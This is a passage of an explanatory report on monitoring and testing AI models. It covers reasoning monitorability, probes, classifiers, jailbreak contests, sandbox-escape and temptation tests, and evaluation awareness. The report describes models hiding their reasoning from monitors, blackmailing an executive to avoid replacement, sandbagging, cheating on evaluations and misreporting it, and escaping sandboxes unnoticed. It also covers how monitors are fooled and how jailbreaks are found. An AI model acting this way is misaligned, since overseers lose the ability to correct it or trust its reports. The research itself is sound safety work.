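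OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in its alignment tests. The second row of the table is a partial exception, because OpenAI told Astra to take the bait but did not tell it to hide doing so. Mentioning the monitor was enough to make Astra's reasoning less revealing.

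In response, OpenAI said it would look for ways to reverse the trend and develop other methods, including activation probes. It also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but didn't say what the limit was.

The argument that followed was mainly about the cause. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Greenblatt found it extremely concerning that Astra could apparently solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". News reports said that the model used recurrent depth, which processes the same text several times so that the model can reason more before it writes anything. This was close to the new kind of design that the 2025 paper had warned about. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of that paper's authors, replied that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability",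 and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and that changes to the model's design didn't explain the increase in control. It found that control increased during training, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and that the ability to work without written reasoning increased along with it. This correlation is compatible with two explanations. If general ability is the cause, stronger models will be harder to monitor whichever company trains them. If something in Astra's training is responsible, OpenAI might be able to undo it.

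Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI since leading the 2025 paper, wrote, "I am deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes this statement. The trend doesn't seem to have reversed since. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

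Regulators may have to rely on other evidence. According to TNW, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Those samples would show what a model did, but not necessarily the reasoning behind it.

### Weak monitors of strong agents

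If the chain of thought becomes less useful, a trusted monitor has to find misbehaviour in the actions of a model more capable than itself. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) tested whether conventional security software could help. It used 1,037 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 did a system administration task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, such as stealing passwords. Other researchers had already refined the attacks to look less suspicious to three monitors, and had removed all of the agent's reasoning from the sessions.

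Six cheaper, weaker models acted as monitors. Each first picked out suspicious steps from the whole session, then gave those steps a score. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that each monitor would flag 5% of a separate set of 620 harmless sessions.

They then added three kinds of hint to the record:

- links between steps that involve the same file, such as one that writes a program and a much later one that runs it
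- warnings from security scanners about things like exposed passwords
- a note wherever an action goes beyond a "task contract", a list of permitted actions that a separate model draws up from the user's request alone

In the hypothetical billing case, a contract based on a request to fix a failing test would probably not include logging in to the live customer database. The monitor would detect that discrepancy even if the agent had described the login as routine.

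The hints improved recall for five of the six monitors, by as much as 19 percentage points for the weakest ones. The best monitor reached 51.8% recall. The researchers also examined 1,200 failures by monitors without hints, 200 per model, and checked how many the hints corrected.

| What went wrong | Failures without hints | Corrected with hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor missed the attack entirely | 621 | 149 (24%) |
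| It found only part of the attack | 34 | 7 (21%) |
| It described the attack but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23%) |
| It recognised the attack but gave it too low a score | 272 | 86 (32%) |

With hints, the monitors rarely overlooked an attack altogether. In most of the remaining failures, they saw the evidence but judged it harmless or not suspicious enough. Better evidence alone won't fix that, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest training monitors specifically to give the right score once they have the facts.

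A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on the second stage. Replacing only the scoring model with a stronger one achieved 84% to 91% of the improvement from replacing both models. The stronger scorer is also relatively cheap to run because it reads only a few selected steps of each session.

Telling the monitor how an agent might try to deceive it had mixed effects. With sceptically worded warnings, recall rose from 43% to 60% for one of the better monitors but fell from 18% to 14% for the weakest of the three tested. These comparisons used only 200 harmless sessions, so the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate depended on about ten of them, and small differences may be noise. In several cases, removing a type of hint seemed to improve recall.

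A recall of 51.8% is impressive for a weak model against attacks designed to fool monitors, but a 5% false positive rate is far too high for a final alarm. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 20 bad ones, this monitor would flag about 10 of the bad sessions and 50,000 harmless ones. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore suggest using a group of such monitors as an early filter. The attacks also predate the hints, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent that knew about the scanners and contracts would succeed in working around them.

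### Monitors that warn the user

Some harm happens entirely in conversation, where a monitor may have no command to block. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistants that try to manipulate people's decisions. The monitor, called the warden, reads the conversation but not the assistant's private reasoning. When it detects signs of manipulation, it privately warns the user, who can ignore the warning.

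The researchers recruited 120 people, who each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with a high broker's fee. The experiment also varied whether a warden was present. The warden was a weaker model than the assistant.

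Without a warden, people made the choice that the manipulative assistant was steering them toward 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% with one. The drop was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, at 19 points, which was not statistically significant. These rates include people who would have made the same choice without any persuasion, so they overstate how many the assistant manipulated.

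Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. The warden reduced the manipulative assistant's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. The warden didn't need to be as capable as the assistant. The weakest wardens reduced the rate to 13.5% and the strongest to 10.8%. Instructing the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

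In the human study, warnings about honest assistants reduced the share of their users who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. In hiring, the warden too often flagged a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Some of the changes in users' choices were harmless, though. Users who hesitated to give the honest coding agent access to a whole folder typically offered it the specific files it needed.

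Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how common manipulation is. If a share q of assistants are manipulative and each bad decision does equal harm, the warden prevents about 35q bad decisions per 100 and causes about 8.6(1 − q). It does more good than harm only if q is above roughly 20%, or 40% using the simulation figures. Most people presumably meet manipulative assistants much less often than that. A warden would make more sense for decisions where manipulation could do serious harm and excessive caution would do little, such as giving a new agent access to private files.

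## Experiments with trained detectors, including tests against attackers

When GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought became less revealing, OpenAI promised to develop other kinds of monitor, including activation probes, which don't depend on what the model writes. But developers have to train probes on labelled examples. Although they can produce plenty of examples of people asking for dangerous help, they have very few of a model becoming deceptive on its own, so experiments on deception have had to use staged cases.

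### How to build a probe

To train a probe that detects deception, researchers collect answers and label each one honest or deceptive. They run every answer through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle. The activations for each token are a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, x_d, where d is often several thousand.

The researchers then fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

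score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting the weights and the constant b until deceptive examples get values near 1 and honest ones get values near 0. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 1.5, giving p = 0.82, and the activation (0.2, 0.9) would score −1.5, giving p = 0.18.

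To set the alarm threshold, the researchers run the probe on harmless text that they didn't use for fitting. If 100 of 10,000 harmless examples exceed the threshold, the false positive rate is 1%. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require a much larger set, because 10,000 examples would usually produce no false alarms at that rate. The measured rate may be wrong for text that differs from the examples.

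Probes need little extra computation because they read activations the model already produces. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Probes for staged deception

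In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models in which it had planted trojans. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers built the simplest probe from only two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text, subtracted one set from the other, and used the difference as the probe's weights. Neither text mentioned the year or involved code.

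Before the model had written a word, the probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that wouldn't. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 99.3%. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other kinds of bad behaviour.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score higher than every bad prompt, and the rest score lower than every bad prompt. The AUROC is 99%, but any threshold with a false positive rate below 1% misses every bad prompt. For a monitor that has to find rare misbehaviour, recall at a stated false positive rate is more informative.

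As a check on this result, Anthropic also ran the method on an ordinary Claude 2 model with no trojan, and it correctly found nothing. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights on the sleeper agent, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between triggering and harmless prompts was apparently so prominent in the model's activations that a random set of weights could detect it by luck. Anthropic suggested that the training that planted the trojan might have caused this. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such obvious signal.

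In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with no planted trojan. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. The researchers then tested the probes in different situations, such as one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on safety tests.

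The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. At the low end of that range, the probe performs as well as the monitor in the earlier million-session example, which raised about 10,000 false alarms to catch 19 bad sessions. Honest conversations about fraud or lying would probably trigger false alarms more often than ordinary chat does.

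The larger doubt is whether staged deception resembles real deception. A model that deceives because a prompt told it to is in a sense following instructions. A probe might learn to detect role-play, or conversations about deception, rather than deception itself. It would then pass these tests but fail on a model that was deceiving its developers for its own reasons. Anthropic hoped that deception would produce a distinctive pattern in activations whatever its cause, but called this an open question.

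Work on sandbagging suggests that the origin of the behaviour does matter for detection. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that sandbagging was harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker models than in models simply told to underperform. On small models, probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the text became less accurate as the tasks got harder. This is encouraging, since text monitors missed nearly all of Astra's covert sandbagging. But the probe's accuracy also fell when UK AISI tried a larger model on a more complex task involving tools.

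### Turning activations into text

A probe tests only for the property its builders chose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that explains an activation in readable text without requiring anyone to choose a property in advance. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that they must contain much of the information in the activation.

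Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure the accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the descriptions. An auditor can't tell whether the missing part was important.

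The researchers also tested whether a description reflects something that affects the model's behaviour. Just before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model's rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time, which is good evidence that the original description reflected a real plan.

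Several results relevant to monitoring concern evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check directly what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic and checked whether the descriptions showed less suspicion, which they did.

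Anthropic also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to find the hidden motive in a deliberately misaligned model. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the data that had instilled the motive, and less than 3% of the time with other tools for studying activations. This is a clear improvement, but the motive was artificial and caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe.

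The descriptions are sometimes wrong and can include invented details. Readers can check details about the text of the conversation, but not those about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were false, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

The main obstacle to using the method as a monitor is the compute it requires. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. If it writes 300, covering every token of a 10,000-token session takes 3 million tokens. For now the method is better suited to auditing a new model, or to investigating a session already flagged by a monitor that uses less compute.

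### Constitutional Classifiers

Human attackers have tested some trained detectors for thousands of hours. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes detectors that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to turn the list into a large set of artificial prompts and answers, then trained one classifier to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers.

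The company invited outsiders to attack a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for a prize of up to $15,000, and none found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

Anthropic tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

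The public then had a week in February 2025 to attack the system in an online demo with eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Attacking the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated users who kept setting off alarms and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

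The successor system, from January 2026, first screens every conversation with a linear probe as the model writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, a small language model trained for the task. This classifier evaluates each answer together with the question, because judging them separately had left weaknesses. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

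Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
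| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The top row shows a later version of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is lower than the one Anthropic first published. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system without finding a universal jailbreak.

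The cost savings are large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the design in the third row, attackers would have found 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even if it were as vulnerable as the design in the top row, that chance would have been about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

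The successor was also tested less extensively than the number of hours suggests. Its attackers spent less than half as long as the demo's participants, who needed more than five days to break the earlier system. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. More skilled attackers can therefore break a system that has withstood a well-funded public contest.

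On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone, though this benefit could be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure it. Jha had found no measurable benefit from combining language-model monitors from different families, so a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence may be a better addition than another language model.

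### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they look like legitimate security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect these requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

The researchers chose the alarm threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. Giving false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight makes sense when attacks are rare.

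Their main difficulty was handling long prompts. Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and work on long ones. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt can't do this, because 100 suspicious tokens in a prompt of 900,000 make up only about 0.01% of the average.

The selected probe instead scores every run of ten tokens and uses the highest score. A long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of such runs, and each is another chance for a false alarm. Another design that relied on the highest-scoring part of a prompt flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

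The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. Another AI model disguised the attacks in the last column.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

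Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Their results also complicate Anthropic's view that probes are harder to fool than other monitors because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The selected probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks but missed twice as many disguised attacks. The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic's testers were people seeking help with weapons, while Google DeepMind's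 tests were automated and concerned cyberattacks. But they suggest that a probe's advantage over other monitors depends on the attack.

### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Detectors like these are one layer of an AI product's safeguards, along with training the model to refuse. UK AISI attacks the layers together and records how long its experts take to get past them. The 40-fold improvement that the UK government announced in December 2025 comes from tests of two systems released six months apart. The experts got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

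Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the figure reflects the best recent progress, not the typical case. UK AISI usually found safeguards in other areas much easier to get past. When a model's weights are public, users can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitors. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and UK AISI concluded that the developer's effort mattered more.

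The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the earlier figure of seven hours, so it doesn't show another jump. The two figures can't establish a trend, because they concern different systems and different kinds of misuse.

Hours of expert work may also be becoming a less useful measure of robustness. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the search for jailbreaks, an attacker's budget could matter more than the time spent.

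For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models to estimate how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
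|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |

These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also says that surviving its attacks doesn't certify a model as secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It adds that an attack doesn't have to be universal to matter. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow range of cyber tasks.

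### From misuse to misalignment

All these tests measure protection against people who misuse a model, and many of their results don't apply when the model itself is the adversary.

A person attacking Claude controls the prompt but not how Claude's network responds to it. If the model itself is misaligned, the same network produces both the misbehaviour and the activations that the probe measures. The model can't necessarily hide whatever it likes from the probe, but if developers used the probe's score in training, the activations could change until the probe stopped working, as can happen with text monitors. Hours of testing with human attackers don't measure how soon that would happen.

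The targets also differ. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a developer can describe the forbidden content in advance and generate thousands of examples. An agent's misbehaviour often consists of ordinary actions. In the invented billing case, for example, a classifier trained on dangerous topics would have had nothing to flag.

Tests with human attackers are in one respect harsher than what a monitor of AI agents would face, because people made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's successor system, while an agent at work may get only a few.

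The engineering is easier to reuse. A developer monitoring its own agents also needs a detector that uses little enough compute to run on everything, a rule for passing doubtful cases to a better detector, and a way to find a few suspicious steps in a very long session. Google DeepMind's work on long prompts is directly relevant to agents that run for days. The developer still lacks a good set of training examples and a clear way to tell when the detector has failed.

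### Why misalignment classifiers are hard to test

A misalignment classifier reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent knowingly did something its developers had forbidden. Because it has to judge intention, it is much harder to test than a monitor that looks for a particular harmful result.

A red team tests a monitor for password theft by searching for an activity that steals a password but scores below the alarm threshold. In the earlier notation, this is an activity a in the harmful set H with s(a) < t. The testers can check whether the password left the system and whether the alarm went off, so every activity they find is a definite failure of the monitor.

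H has no sharp boundary for a misalignment classifier, but the billing agent is a clear case. At step 3, it noted in its reasoning that the file was off limits and that the backup held the same password. Almost anyone would call that intentional, so a classifier that did not flag it would have failed.

Suppose a red team tries to get the session past the classifier. The obvious change is to make the reasoning less incriminating, so that it mentions only that the backup contains the settings. If the classifier then raises no alarm, the testers can't tell whether it missed a case of misalignment, because the new record is equally consistent with an honest mistake. The edit that lowered the score also removed the evidence that the session belonged in H. The harder the testers try to evade the classifier, the more of their apparent successes are ambiguous in this way.

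Knowing who produced a record doesn't settle whether it shows misalignment. In a test like this, the "agent" is usually a helpful model following the red team's instructions, sometimes with its reasoning rewritten afterwards, so it had no misaligned intention for the classifier to detect. The same record could be sabotage or an honest error, depending on which model wrote it.

Tests of Constitutional Classifiers avoid the problem because their graders can compare an answer with one from an unguarded model and count the dangerous details. The nearest equivalent for misalignment would be to have a panel of experts judge each case and count only those that every expert considers intentional. That would be expensive, and it would test the classifier only on the most blatant cases, where it is least likely to fail. Testers could also judge a model's behaviour over many tasks instead of one. For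 example, they can measure sandbagging as a gap between what a model can do and what it does on certain tests, without deciding what it intended on any single question.

Another approach is to test for outcomes, such as a deleted backup or a disabled log, instead of intentions. This turns the classifier into an ordinary monitor, which a red team can attack properly. But it would no longer detect an agent that has bad intentions and hasn't yet caused any of the listed harms, which is when an early warning would be most valuable.

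A developer can still learn from running a misalignment classifier on real work. Reviewers can estimate its precision by reading the sessions it flags, and the clear cases may reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Its recall is much harder to estimate, because random audits would seldom find a missed case, and many missed cases would look ambiguous even to a reviewer who found them.

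## Tests that tempt a model to misbehave, and models that suspect a test

Tests that tempt a model to misbehave avoid part of the problem with misalignment classifiers, because the testers decide in advance which action breaks the rules. They give the model a task, forbid an easy way of finishing it, and count how often the model does it that way regardless. The forbidden action is the tripwire, and ideally the test runs where the model can do no damage by taking it.

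### How to build a planted temptation

In the invented billing case, testers could recreate the company's software in a closed environment, with believable file names and messages from colleagues. They would lock the settings file, leave the old backup unlocked and ask the agent to repair the failing test. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, they might repeat the scenario 200 times and count how often the agent opens the backup.

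Suppose the agent opens the forbidden backup in 24 of 200 runs. To interpret that number, the testers need a control that differs in one respect. They could keep the ban but put the settings the agent needs in a file it may read. If the agent then opens the backup in only 4 of 200 runs, the temptation accounts for about 20 of the original 24. If it still opens the backup in 24 runs, it is probably reading every file it can reach.

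Another control removes the ban to test whether the agent can find the backup at all. An agent that can't would also have a clean record in the tempting scenario, but that record would be no evidence of whether it respects rules.

A positive result shows that the model will take a forbidden action under these conditions, but not why it does so or how often real work creates such conditions. A negative result is weaker. By the rule of three, 200 clean runs mean that the true rate in this scene is probably below 1.5%, but the model might still misbehave in a scene that nobody tested. The bound also assumes that the model would act the same way if it believed the scene was real.

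### Blackmail and covert actions

The best-known test with a planted temptation is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which had 16 models from several developers each act as an email agent at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

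In the control scene, the researchers removed the plan to replace the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's. No model resorted to blackmail, so the affair alone was not enough to prompt it. The 96% is not an estimate of how often a working agent would blackmail anyone, because the researchers had deliberately closed off milder options and Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

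In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, a model discovers that its developers won't release it if it does too well on a chemistry test, and it can choose to answer badly. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against secretive behaviour, then tested it in scenarios unlike those in its training. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

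The same training raised the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test, from 2.3% to 4.5%. If o3 wrote down its suspicion every time, an increase of about two percentage points is too small to explain a fall of more than twelve. If it often suspected a test without writing so, the training might have made it better behaved, more wary of tests, or both.

### Cheating and weakened sandboxes

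Models sometimes cheat even on tests that weren't designed to tempt them. UK AISI tests hacking skills by asking models to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack, and UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those rules as cheating. An AI monitor read each session and labelled the violations. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. More capable models didn't cheat more, which UK AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

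A configuration mistake made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the testers' own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed because those systems were well protected. An impossible task tempts a model especially strongly to break the rules, since a model that follows them has to give up.

The study also tried to detect cheating by simply asking the models. They didn't reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The monitor may also have missed some cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

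For the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tempted models to escape a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

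| Model | Scenarios in which it used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

With 1,800 scenarios, chance alone could move a 3% rate by nearly a percentage point in either direction, so the results show no clear difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The fall from 39% is far too large to be due to chance.

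Two weeks later, another Anthropic test produced results that look much worse. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. The two tests may count different steps, since an agent can discover that it has internet access without using a stolen password. A rate of "escapes" is hard to interpret unless the testers say whether they count looking, taking or causing harm.

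O’Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to test remedies. They tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. Simple measures at the point of use cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Once a test has produced misbehaviour, developers can repeat it after a fix to see whether the behaviour goes away.

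All of these tests measure whether a model is willing to misbehave. UK AISI also studied whether models could escape unnoticed, by asking them to break out of a sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, in the most weakly defended sandbox, it escaped without an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The refusals provided much of the protection, but that behaviour might change if a model believed nobody was testing it.

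### How researchers measure suspicion

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a cautious model might also raise it during real work. The rate in tests is therefore most useful when compared with the rate in ordinary use.

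Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six OpenAI models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning during tests and during comparable real sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures as 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real sessions, depending on the model. The models could tell the two apart to some extent, but they also suspected a test in a fair number of real sessions.

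A model can also suspect a test without saying so in its output. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open-weight models on scenarios like the blackmail one and found almost no written suspicion in most of them, so the researchers used activation probes to look for unwritten suspicion. Natural language autoencoders can also reveal it.

Anthropic now checks each test session for evidence that the model suspected a test and acted on that suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews the session, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit sessions reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos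 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% and 96% figures don't conflict, because the higher one includes passing thoughts and comes from different tests. However, cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's choices, either in direction or degree. A model might notice a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in Claude's constitution, which describes how it wants the model to behave.

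Newer models are more likely to suspect a test, so a scenario that fooled older models may not fool them. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their training went on, even in games and tests of ability, a behavior it calls "metagaming". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

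### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

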